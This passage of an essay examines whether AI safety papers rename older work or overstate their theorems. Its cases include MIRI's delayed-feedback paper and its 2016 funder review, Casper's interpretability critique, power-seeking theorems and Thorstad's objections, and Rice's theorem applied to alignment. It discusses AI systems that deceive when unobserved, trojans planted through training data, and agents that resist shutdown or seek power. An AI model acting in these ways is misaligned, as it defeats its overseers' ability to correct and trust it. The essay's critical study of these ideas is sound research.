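The paper's definition of P# also contains a mistake. By prediction n, the learner is supposed to have seen the first ⌈log₁₀(0.9n)⌉ outcomes (the brackets mean rounding up). For n = 1,000,000 that is six outcomes, all from the first two coins. But the learner has finished exactly six coins by then, so "outcomes" should presumably be "coins". The argument still holds, but the mistake would have been easier to spot in the older notation, which gives each prediction an explicit delay.

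A second reviewer doubted the argument itself, and thought that the 50% forecaster's expected regret in P# would go to zero. Whether it does depends on the order of two operations, as with Lucas and Moll's claim about growth. If we first average each forecaster's loss over all the ways the coins could land, the 50% forecaster is the best and has no regret. Under the paper's definition, we instead pick the best forecaster for each sequence of tosses and then average the regret. At the end of every run, one of the gamblers has beaten the 50% forecaster by at least 0.15 per prediction, so the average can't go to zero. The older framework defines consistency in the same order, so the dictionary shows that MIRI is right on this point.

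### What was left over

Much of the paper's vocabulary renames old ideas. The first reviewer was right that the framework was old and that, as Soares conceded, the notation was needlessly unusual. Joulani and colleagues describe an earlier proof, for constant delays, that uses a sequence of rewards that changes only about once per delay. P# uses much the same trick with delays that keep growing. But the paper is more than a notational variant, because the reviewer also granted that neither of its two main results had appeared before: that no learner can be consistent in this setting, and that EvOp converges anyway.

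The value of the new part is a separate question. The first reviewer called the negative result trivial. A third reviewer compared the positive result with older work on covariate shift. Because answers from slow computations arrive late, the answers a learner has seen are an unrepresentative sample. This does little harm if the model is well-specified, meaning that the truth is among its hypotheses, and assuming a Bayes-optimal forecaster is much the same as assuming a well-specified model.

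That reviewer found only two differences. The outcomes in MIRI's setting need not be independent draws from a single distribution, and the learner has to match the best forecaster on each prediction, not just on average. The reviewer couldn't see why the stricter requirement mattered. Soares answered that MIRI wanted a system that faces all computations in one stream and learns to predict the predictable ones. Low average regret doesn't guarantee this, because if digits of π turn up ever more rarely in the stream, a learner can get every one wrong and still have an average regret that tends to zero.

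Before the reviews arrived, Soares predicted that people would complain about missing simplifications, and argued that most of the usual ones would disconnect the work from the problem MIRI cared about. His argument justifies keeping an awkward assumption, but not describing it in unfamiliar symbols.

Other researchers have since studied unbounded delays in the usual vocabulary. *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays* (Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin) handles them by skipping rounds with excessive delays. *Multi-agent online optimization with delays* (Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2022) extends a range of existing results to delays that may be unbounded.

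*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) is a clearer case of a useful restatement. It orders events by when feedback arrives, which splits regret into the regret of a learner without delays and a term for how far the predictions drift while feedback is outstanding. The delayed problem then becomes one without delays but with a penalty for changing predictions. Using this form, the paper obtains better guarantees than earlier work, and the first guarantees for a variant in which the learner sees only the losses at two points each round. It also proves that several measures of delay used in different papers are equivalent, so part of its contribution is to translate between existing terms.

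### Casper's charge against interpretability researchers

A similar dispute has run for years in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Stephen Casper, an MIT PhD student when the podcast AXRP interviewed him (2023), argued in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* that AI safety researchers had repeatedly reinvented or renamed other people's work. He described their community as small and close-knit, and said he had often heard its members advise newcomers to start projects without reading much first.

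Casper's best-documented example concerns neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Researchers had studied the "entanglement" of concepts across neurons since at least 2012 and had produced a large literature under that name. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues called such neurons "polysemantic", wrote of "superposition", and mentioned the entanglement literature once, without a citation. Casper acknowledges that later work by safety researchers discussed older research much more thoroughly, but he thinks the separate vocabularies may have kept apart two groups working on the same problem.

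Suppose a network represents two features, A and B, with one neuron whose activity is A + B and another whose activity is A − B. Both neurons respond to both features, so the neurons are polysemantic and the features are entangled. We can still recover A by adding the two activities and halving the result.

If the network instead represents three features with two neurons, as three directions 120 degrees apart, no change of coordinates can give each feature its own neuron. "Superposition" often means this more specific situation, in which features outnumber neurons, so "entanglement" doesn't fully translate it. But Casper points out that a 1989 paper had already studied how to represent more concepts than there are dimensions, under the name "distributed coding". Together, the two older terms cover nearly all of the newer vocabulary, and Casper's charge mostly holds for these concepts. It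 doesn't apply to what researchers found when they looked for such neurons in real networks.

Casper's other examples are weaker. He called detecting deception in AI systems an almost identical technical problem to detecting trojans. Trojans are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a network, usually by tampering with its training data, and that appear only in response to a trigger. A system that behaves well until it finds itself unobserved fits this description. But one commenter replied that deception doesn't reliably make behaviour look very different. For example, a system might mislead every user by choosing true but unrepresentative facts. A trojan detector would have no trigger to find in such a system, so treating the two problems as almost identical leaves out an important kind of deception.

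Casper also compared mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the algorithm a network has learned, with program synthesis, in which software writes a program from a specification or examples. Program synthesis is very hard to scale, and he inferred that explaining tiny networks by hand would not help much with large ones. A commenter thought researchers might well learn from program synthesis but found the charge of renaming "far too strong", and noted that toy problems have often led to theories that help with real ones. Casper answered that he had seen no clear trend towards competitive engineering work in six years. By this point they were arguing about whether the research would be useful rather than about terminology.

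The same discussion turned to finite factored sets, Garrabrant's mathematical theory of causation. One participant had compared it with academic research on how to study causes before anyone has chosen the variables. When asked where that literature already contained the theory, the participant said that it didn't, and that the two approaches addressed the same question with different frameworks. The participant still thought that people who ignore hundreds of others working on the same question are unlikely to find anything new. That seems a fair reason to read the literature, but it is much weaker than claiming that Garrabrant renamed an existing theory.

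According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, many researchers in natural language processing also accused mechanistic interpretability of "rediscovering" their methods. Its proponents replied that their detailed, mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight. The strength of this reply depends on what "mechanistic" means. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the word. In the narrowest, a mechanistic study must make a causal claim, and a reader can check whether an older paper made one. In a broader technical use, any study of a model's internals counts, which would include much of the older work. The other two uses refer to a cultural movement and to the whole field of interpretability, so they don't describe a method.

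The groups are at least less separate than they were. Casper co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities.

One of Casper's critics said that reinventing and reframing are valuable in themselves, and Casper replied that he knew of no good argument for this. MIRI's paper suggests one, since its odd framing helped lead to logical induction. A specialist content with the usual questions about delayed feedback would have had little reason to pursue that line of research. But the benefit came from MIRI's unusual question, which it could have asked in the standard notation.

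New terms are still sometimes useful when the old ones are clumsy or too broad. An author can avoid most of the trouble they cause by including a table that lists them beside their older equivalents. For MIRI's framework, this table takes half a page. With it, the reviewers could have spent their time on the terms that have no older equivalent.

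## Theorems that do not support the claims made for them

A theorem can be new, correct and nontrivial without supporting a paper's main claim. One way to check is to remove the theorem and see which conclusions lose support. For example, removing the spurious theorem from the Adam paper leaves the case for Adam intact.

If a conclusion does fall, the reader should list what else it depends on. The author has to defend each item in some other way, and a flawless proof doesn't make up for a weak item.

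The power-seeking theorems grew out of an older, informal argument that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference. Intelligent agents with very different goals will therefore all try to gain power and avoid shutdown, according to this argument. Sceptics replied that the argument projects human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by proving what optimal policies usually look like.

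### Counting reward functions

The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent acting over time. It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more reward over time.

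Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Going left leads to a shutdown state that it can never leave. Going right leads to a junction where it picks one of three rooms and stays there forever. Without discounting, only the average reward over an endless future matters, so the rewards at the fork and the junction make no difference. The agent should go left if shutdown has the highest reward of the four final states, and right otherwise. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each final state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4.

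The figure changes with heavy discounting. An agent that cares only about the next step compares the rewards for shutdown and the junction, and each is higher half the time.

The count also works without any random draws. Take the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4, which fit the four final states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them and a room gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues use "most" and "tend" in this sense. They take a reward function, list every way to reshuffle its rewards among the states, and count. One option tends to be optimal over another if, for every reward function, at least as many reshufflings favour it as oppose it. ("At least as many" includes a tie, so an agent at a perfectly symmetrical fork tends to go left and also tends to go right. They prove separately when the tie breaks.)

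The general result concerns environments where the long-run outcomes in one direction contain a copy of those in the other. In such environments, swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the smaller set of outcomes into part of the larger one. In the example, one can swap shutdown with the first room. The swap turns every reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger, and it never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so at least as many reward functions favour the larger set as the smaller. Agents maximising average reward therefore tend not to end up in any one particular final state when they could reach others, and designers often represent shutdown as such a state.

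"Power" has a technical meaning here too. The POWER of a state s is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V\*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. E averages over reward functions, and the fraction keeps the result finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and no discounting, shutdown has a POWER of 0.5 and the junction has 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

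Seeking POWER isn't always optimal. In one small environment in the paper's appendix, moving to a state with a POWER of 0.75 is optimal for only a third of the reward functions drawn, while moving to a state with a POWER of 0.67 is optimal for the other two thirds. An earlier version of the paper claimed that taking more control is always useful, and a reader objected with a similar example. Turner agreed that he had worded the sentence badly, and the revised version stresses the symmetries that the proof requires.

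### What the claim still needs

If we delete the theorem, the informal argument about resources and shutdown survives, because people made it for years without one. The conclusion that falls is narrower: in certain environments, a tendency to avoid shutdown follows from the layout of the options, with no human-like instinct in the agent. That is a real answer to the sceptics. But it's a long way from the claim that future AI systems will seek power over people, which also needs at least the following:

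- The real environment has the required symmetry, with shutdown as one final state among many.
- The trained system chooses as though it were maximising a reward over states.
- The goals it ends up with do not fall mostly among the exceptions.
- Keeping its options open means taking power from people, and enough of it to cause a disaster.

The third assumption is the weakest part of the counting argument, because nobody chooses a reward function by randomly rearranging rewards. Suppose each of the six arrangements that favour shutdown is w times as likely as each of the other 18. The agent then goes left with probability 6w/(6w + 18), or w/(w + 3). With N other final states instead of three, the probability is w/(w + N).

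| Other final states | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 27 | w = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 90% | 99.7% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 9.1% | 47% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.6% | 50% |

We can determine which row applies by counting reshufflings, but not which column. The bottom row gives pessimists some support, because a mild preference for safe reward functions makes little difference when there are a thousand alternatives. But a designer who assigns 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else has a much stronger preference.

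Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, saying in a footnote that some reshufflings may be more likely than others and in their discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that specifying one may be hard, which is plausible, but the theorem doesn't measure how hard it is.

A network also may not learn to pursue the reward it was trained on, so applying the count requires knowing how learned goals are distributed. There is no reason to expect them to be spread evenly over reshufflings, because training favours whatever does well on tasks that people chose.

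The paper's wording sometimes claims more than its proofs support. Its discussion warns that average-optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". A reader will probably take "generally" as a forecast about real machines, but the proof supports it only as a count of reshuffled rewards. The paper does say, a page later, that its results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. As with Lucas and Moll's "asymptotic behavior", an alert reader gets the right message but a hasty one may not.

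### Dropping the optimal agent

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, found that the argument does not need the second assumption, optimality, which real systems rarely satisfy. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and chooses an outcome from either set A or set B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single reshuffling turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.

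The proof also works by counting. Suppose Pac-Man can end up with a ghost, an apple or a cherry, worth 10, 5 and 0 to him, so he picks the ghost. If we swap the ghost's value with the apple's, he picks the apple, and if we swap it with the cherry's, he picks the cherry. Each arrangement of values that favours the ghost can be turned into two that favour fruit in this way, and the results are all different. Of the six possible arrangements, two favour the ghost and four favour fruit. In general, if n reshufflings each turn every arrangement that favours A (here, the ghost) into one that favours B (fruit), and the results are all different, then at least n arrangements favour B for each one that favours A.

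Many procedures meet the condition, including one that picks an outcome at random and one that accepts any plan above some threshold, but a procedure that always picks the ghost does not meet it.

The proof depends on B being the larger set, not on power. The title calls choosing from B "seeking power" because the agent usually has to stay alive to reach most outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli give an example where the same counting argument can give the opposite result. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has five possible first moves. Suppose it will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If changing the settings redirects its first move, most settings make it choose one of the other four moves and die. If changing them redirects where it ends up, most settings make it climb down and live. To apply the theorem, we have to know which kind of redirection training allows.

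They argue that better training methods allow more of the second kind. DQN, an older algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room of the game, whichever items it is rewarded for, so nobody can redirect it to the other rooms. A better explorer can find a sword elsewhere and will fetch it if swords earn more reward than the key in the first room. They then extend the argument to advanced real-world systems, assuming that different rewards would instil different internal goals. They correctly label this passage as speculation.

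### Thorstad's five challenges

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the case for an AI catastrophe depends on the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue some goal so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He calls this claim catastrophic goal pursuit and raises five challenges to theorems that people cite in support of it.

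Thorstad calls the first problem "premise shifting", because the theorems by Turner and colleagues establish something other than the premise that the argument needs. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Likewise, an agent might value keeping its options open without wanting to rule the world. Disempowering people might even reduce its options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. This objection succeeds against anyone who cites the theorems as proof of catastrophe. It is less fair to Turner and colleagues, who present the step from avoiding shutdown to hoarding resources only as a conjecture.

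Their definition of power also makes that step harder. As Thorstad points out, an agent that considers shutdown the best outcome can count as seeking power when it shuts itself down. Turner and colleagues similarly noted that shutdown is the state with the most POWER if every reward function under consideration rewards only shutdown.

The "wise fool" problem is that theorists imagine agents clever enough to overpower humanity, yet model them with simple reinforcement learning, which psychologists consider inadequate for human thought. This objection is less convincing, because a Markov decision process describes the agent's situation but not how it thinks, so an optimal policy could come from very sophisticated reasoning. Thorstad has a better point when he says that such an agent would weigh reasons for and against shutdown. But a theorist could represent the result of weighing them as a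 high or low reward for shutdown. The reasons then affect which reward functions are plausible, and the question is again how to weight the reward functions when counting them.

That question is central to the challenge he calls "designer neutrality", the most damaging of the five. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the system. An agent's behaviour under its own reward function doesn't depend on what it would do under a reshuffled one, so the count has to be about which reward functions designers might have produced instead. It is informative only if they could easily have produced any of the alternatives. Defenders can reply that designers make mistakes, and that mistakes scattered evenly over the possibilities would favour survival more often than shutdown. But they would have to show that mistakes do scatter this way, and neither paper offers an argument for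 that.

For "threat durability", Thorstad proposes replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can move around but never leave. In the example of the fork, suppose Dreamland contains nine states where the agent can stay. Nine of the twelve final states are now on the left, so going left is optimal for 3/4 of the draws. If we believe the count, we can make AI systems tend to retire peacefully by adding enough states to Dreamland. If we think that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, we are no longer treating every reshuffling alike, and we also lose the argument that agents tend to avoid shutdown.

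Dreamland gives us little reason to feel safer, since we don't know whether a trained system would want to go there, but it works better as an objection to counting states. A critic of the theorems made a related objection on a forum by adding a log of the agent's actions to the environment. Suppose that after going left the agent can still press one of three buttons that do nothing, and the log records which one. There are now three final states on each side, and the probability falls from 3/4 to 1/2, though nothing important has changed. Turner replied that the goals people want to give AI systems are rarely about such logs. This is surely right, but it relies on a claim about which goals are likely, as Thorstad says the argument must.

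In the last challenge, "amorality", an agent can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If helping is best according to the true moral values, three quarters of the ways to reshuffle those values favour one of the other acts. Yet we don't conclude that a moderately decent person will probably harm her. Thorstad adds that existing AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgments. This is evidence that they understand morality, but much weaker evidence that it motivates them, and pessimists worry mainly about motivation. So the example shows that we can't infer probable harm from the proportion of reshufflings alone, but it doesn't show that AI systems will be decent.

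### Turner's reassessment

Turner himself later criticised the first paper. He came to think that its focus on optimal policies was misleading for alignment, and wrote that it relied heavily on the mistaken idea that a trained system tries to maximise reward. He added disclaimers to the paper. He hesitated to publicise the second paper because he feared it would encourage worries about utility maximisation that he had come to think were subtly misguided. He still likes the mathematics, and considers the first paper well written within its scope. In 2024 he added that he had become less pessimistic about solving the technical side of alignment.

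Turner thinks more highly of the retargetability result, because it has some chance of applying to realistic agents and training methods. It requires only that changing the training signal changes where the system ends up, not that the system maximises anything. Researchers can test this in simulation by training on many different rewards. If the behaviour can't be redirected, the theorem doesn't apply. Systems trained to imitate people are harder to redirect, which he counts in their favour.

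The condition is also hard to avoid, because engineers want training methods that can produce systems for many different tasks. Because of the retargetability theorem, a critic can no longer dismiss the whole argument on the grounds that real systems aren't optimal, and has to argue instead about which settings are likely.

### Alignment and Rice's theorem

Several papers draw an even broader conclusion from an easier theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. They claim that it makes alignment undecidable. Rice proved that for any property of what programs compute, if some programs have it and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) used this kind of reasoning to argue that it is mathematically impossible to ensure that a sufficiently complex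 AI never acts unsafely.

The blog post *The hard problem of hard alignment* has a version for language models. Suppose someone owns a checker that can take any language model and always answer correctly whether it could ever advocate violence. We can then do the following:

1. Choose any program T and any input x.
2. Build a language model W that runs T on x one step at a time and writes a harmless sentence about each step.
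3. Make W write a sentence advocating violence if T ever finishes.
4. Ask the checker about W.

W can advocate violence exactly when T finishes on x, so we could use the checker to find out whether T ever finishes on x. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every T and x, because one could then write a program that computes the prediction about itself and does the opposite. The checker therefore can't exist.

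This proof supports the conclusion that nobody can build a checker that handles every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. It doesn't follow that nobody can prove a particular system safe. For example, it is easy to show that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never advocate violence. A checker that may answer "don't know" could approve only the systems it can prove safe and reject all the others, including some safe ones. That could be acceptable to engineers who design their systems with the checker in mind.

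For any single program, either a procedure that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer. The difficulty is knowing which, and that takes a proof about the program. Rice's theorem doesn't tell us whether such a proof exists. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, pointed out that the argument does not preclude work on the foundations of AI safety.

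### Machines that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) mostly read the theorem in this limited way. They stress that it concerns an arbitrary AI, and they recommend building systems from parts with proven properties instead of checking finished ones. Their main example is an ordinary neural network, which does a fixed amount of computation and always stops. An input of L bits has 2^L possible values, and a computer could in principle test them all. A prompt of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each allows about 10^2408 inputs, so they call the problem decidable but intractable.

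The title claims more than this, because halting alone doesn't remove the undecidability. Suppose a program takes a number n, runs T for n steps, and prints a forbidden sentence if T has finished by then and a harmless one otherwise. This program halts on every input, but it prints the forbidden sentence for some n exactly when T eventually finishes. A checker for all programs of this kind would therefore again solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Exhaustive testing works in the paper's example because the inputs also have a fixed size.

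Melo and colleagues also propose a less demanding method. A judge function checks each output of the network, and the system replaces any output the function rejects with a harmless default. They write that this proves the system will always be aligned. But if we replace "aligned" with "approved by the judge", the result only restates the system's design, which is to release only outputs the judge approves.

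Their own illustration shows the limits of this guarantee. If a network's confidence that a picture shows a cat can exceed 1, engineers can clip it to between 0 and 1, but the network may still be 99% confident that a dog is a cat. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge, which they set aside as a separate problem. Anyone worried about AI risk will want to know how to define the judge, and the proof doesn't help with that.

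In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects to Melo and colleagues' argument on the grounds that a finite, halting design makes only one system at a time decidable, while a general AI may rewrite itself into a different system. He cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no procedure can list all the logical statements true in every finite structure. He also applies Rice's theorem to self-modification, and proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. He concludes from this that AI cannot be both truly general and certifiably safe over time.

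Gumbau Mezquita's worry about self-modification is reasonable, since a certificate for today's system may not apply to tomorrow's. But he has again ruled out a single method that works for all systems, then drawn a conclusion about each one. Suppose a system can rewrite everything except the judge that filters its outputs, and a timer cuts off any calculation that runs too long. The system can keep changing what it computes indefinitely, and every version will release only approved outputs. He discusses this sort of containment and counts it as a sacrifice, partly because it can restrict the changes a system may make. On that definition, "general" comes close to meaning "free to turn into any program", and few designers would want to certify such a system. He also concedes that someone can verify one fixed system at one moment, which a casual reader might not gather from his conclusion.

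### When a trivial lemma is worth having

Applying Rice's theorem to alignment takes little work. Melo and colleagues say that their formal proof could simply restate the theorem. The counting argument behind retargetability is nearly as short. Such results are trivial lemmas, which follow almost immediately from the definitions or from a known theorem, but some are still useful.

A trivial lemma is useful if it prevents wasted effort. A company that plans to build a universal safety checker should read Rice's theorem first, and then spend the money on designs that are easy to check. Such a lemma can also reveal which assumptions an argument needs. The count, for example, showed that power-seeking arguments don't require optimal agents. And a tiny counterexample can correct a tempting mistake. Readers of the first paper might well have assumed that optimal policies seek POWER by definition,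 and the environment where seeking it is a detour shows that this is false.

An older result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares is harder to judge. They imagine a universe divided into regions, with an agent that moves resources between them. Suppose no change in a region matters to the agent by more than c units of value. They prove that if the agent can gain more than c elsewhere by taking the region's resources, its best plan always involves extracting some. Thorstad finds this unsurprising and gives the example of coffee beans, which he cares little about and grinds up every morning.

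Thorstad is right that the lemma is obvious once someone has stated it, and the fear that an indifferent AI would take our resources is just as plausible without it. But the inequality is useful for seeing what people need to argue about. Anyone who expects a powerful AI to leave humanity alone has to show that it would gain little from our resources or that it would care a great deal about us. Thorstad attempts the second when he replies that designers could simply give the human region a large weight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would then have to explain why designers might fail, and they can't do that with their lemma.

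## Whether expert readers can tell the difference

In Romer's market for lemons, bad papers drive out good ones because readers cannot tell them apart. If experts can tell them apart, mathiness mostly harms outsiders, who can ask an expert. Otherwise, expert advice, peer review and funders' evaluations all offer little protection.

### An equation that means nothing

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science mid-career and came to suspect that his new colleagues were in awe of mathematics they couldn't follow. He tested this in *The nonsense math effect* (2012) on 200 Americans with a postgraduate degree and some experience reading research.

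Each participant read the abstracts of two well-cited papers, one about how foragers share food and one about how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of each paper's research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had picked one of the two abstracts at random and added a sentence to the end of it. The sentence mentioned a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentions sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for. Half the participants saw the equation in one abstract and half in the other, so any difference in how good the two papers sounded cancels out on average.

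| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest compared with the standard deviation of individual gains, which was 21 points. People who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed by the equation as people who had read between 10 and 100.

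Mathematical training seems to have protected people, but that group had only 69 people, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between about −6 and +3. The medical group is too small to support any conclusion. Eriksson acknowledges that the groups may also differ in some way other than their mathematical training. He cites a similar experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made psychological explanations more satisfying to laypeople but not to neuroscientists.

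Tal and Wansink (2014) reported a similar effect in *Blinded with science*, where trivial graphs and formulas made advertisements more persuasive, but Dragicevic and Jansen (2018) could not replicate the findings. Their replication was about charts, so it isn't direct evidence against Eriksson, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on one experiment.

Even taken at face value, Eriksson's result is only mildly reassuring about expert reviewers. His participants earned $0.50 for about five minutes' work, only 12% of them had a PhD, and they read abstracts, not papers. More importantly, a meaningless equation is an easy case for anyone who can read equations. The theorem in the Adam paper was meaningful. To see that it didn't support the paper's main claim, a reader had to understand it, work out what the claim required and compare the two, which nobody in Eriksson's experiment had to do.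 The postdoc who told Lipton to add equations was also talking about reviewers who know plenty of mathematics. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a donor or civil servant who reads an alignment paper than about its referees.

### The 2016 review of MIRI

A better test of expert readers came in 2016, when Open Philanthropy considered granting MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to pay for four to six more full-time researchers. The funder found MIRI's work unusually hard to judge because the work often fell outside any academic subfield and few people were clearly qualified to assess it.

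It asked MIRI for its five most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, with a preference for newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. MIRI sent the following:

- a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on software that reasons about its own proofs
- an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy on a Bayesian notion of approximation
- the paper on respecting logical relations before they are proved
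- the paper on delayed feedback
- logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential

Two of the funder's four technical advisers reviewed each of the four written papers. The advisers were Paul Christiano, Chris Olah, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who two years later co-wrote the critique of mathiness in machine learning. The funder also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers, though its paper-by-paper count of outside reviews adds up to seven. No outsider reviewed logical induction, but MIRI presented it to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, the funder's programme officer for AI risk, who both wrote reviews. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and talked with its staff many times. The advisers and the funder's staff then met for a day to discuss their findings.

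The funder's advisers judged MIRI's work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was a notable exception, and Kosoy's draft got very mixed reviews. The funder summarized the advisers' view by comparing the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years, and the advisers thought a supervised student would do a good deal better. They also mostly doubted that solving the problems MIRI worked on was crucial for making AI safe, especially if deep learning leads to transformative AI within 20 years.

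Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the larger grant. It said it had strong reservations about the research, but it gave other reasons for the money: MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem when few others did, it might bring more technical people into the field, and its staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy was unsure of its verdict, partly because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about the work. Even after a review that involved a dozen experts and 100 hours of study, it still felt that one could make a case for almost any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year.

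### What the reviewers caught

The funder published expert reviews of three of the papers. One outside reviewer of the paper on logical relations asked why anyone should care about the particular properties it required of a reasoner. The paper's algorithm gives each sentence of arithmetic a probability that changes as the algorithm runs and eventually settles. The reviewer pointed out that someone who must decide soon will use an early value, and suspected that there is no general method for working out how close that value is to the final one.

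The suspicion was right. Suppose a program could tell us, for any sentence and any number of steps, whether the current probability is within 1/4 of its final value. We could then do the following:

1. Run the algorithm on a sentence until the program says that the probability is close enough.
2. Print "true" if the probability is above 1/2 and "false" otherwise.

A provable sentence has a final probability of 1, so we would stop at a value above 3/4 and print "true". A disprovable sentence has a final probability of 0, so we would stop below 1/4 and print "false". This procedure would always finish, but logicians have shown that no procedure can always finish and be right about every provable or disprovable sentence. Searching for a proof or a disproof isn't enough, because some sentences have neither and the search would go on forever. So the imagined program can't exist. The reviewer had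 noticed a serious limitation from one paper, and logical induction has much the same one.

The other outside reviewer of that paper wanted "concrete natural examples" in which its algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness and supplied one in his reply. Arithmetic has infinitely many axioms of a certain kind, and some earlier methods treat the truth of each as an independent chance event. Those methods give zero probability to all the axioms being true together, so they can't reason about arithmetic at all. It's a good example, and including it in the paper would have helped the reviewers judge the work.

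An adviser had a different objection to the same paper, that its criterion seems to be about strength more than safety. A reasoner that misses some pattern may be safe if it knows how unsure it should be, while one that meets the criterion may claim to be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as it would correct itself given more time. Soares replied that MIRI wasn't aiming for perfection and was using simple models to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning.

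The most technical error caught was in the delayed-feedback paper. Its algorithm, EvOp, relies on a worse forecaster being unlikely to get far ahead of a Bayes-optimal one by luck. The proof of Lemma 7, on which the main theorem depends, uses a bound on the chance that a random total exceeds a fixed number, but the number it puts into the bound is random.

For example, the chance of getting at least eight heads in ten coin tosses is about 5%, but the chance of getting at least as many heads as you actually get is 100%, even if you get eight. The reviewer used the same kind of extreme case against the lemma and suggested proving the bound separately for each fixed number.

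The reviewer also found that the proof treats certain quantities as if they depended only on past observations, although their definitions involve the length of a sequence that isn't settled until later. The claim that these quantities form a Markov chain had no proof. Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax" and said that clarifications by his co-author Jessica Taylor dealt with both problems. He didn't mention the random number in his reply.

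### Three readers of one paper

The delayed-feedback paper is especially useful here because three experts wrote about it without agreeing on much:

| | Specialist in delayed feedback | Other outside reviewer | Technical adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier work on unbounded delays | Several papers cover it | Knew of none | Compared the problem to covariate shift |
| Difficulty of the results | A couple of weeks for an expert, plus a month or two to write up properly | A day or two for a competent graduate student | Not very difficult |
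| Proof of Lemma 7 | Found specific gaps | Complained of "hand-waving" but didn't name the gaps | Didn't mention any |
| Value for understanding limited reasoners | "Vaguely relevant" | Almost none | Very little |

One of the three readers found the gaps. That is better than in Romer's story about Lucas's faulty proof, which colleagues, referees and editors all let through. But if the funder had sent the paper only to the other two, nobody would have reported a specific hole in the proof of the main theorem. In fairness to the adviser, the funder asked advisers mainly about the paper's importance for AI safety and made comments on technical quality optional.

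The other outside reviewer also thought the setting "far too general to be analyzable theoretically or useful practically", and Soares said he agreed with nearly all of that review. But the reviewer didn't know of the earlier work on unbounded delays, and at one point described the main result, which is about convergence, as showing only that an algorithm finishes in finite time. A reader who makes such mistakes can still be right that a result is minor.

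The three experts agreed that the paper wasn't worth much, though they disagreed about things anyone could check, such as whether earlier papers existed and whether a proof was complete. Their agreement seems to have had better grounds than shared taste, which would tell us little. Two noticed that the paper avoids most of the difficulty by assuming that one of the forecasters is already Bayes-optimal, and two complained about an algorithm that needs too much computation to run. MIRI didn't claim that the result was large either.

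### What MIRI predicted

Before the reviews began, the funder asked Soares to predict how they would go. He gave the following odds for the outside reviewers:

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What the outside reviewers said |
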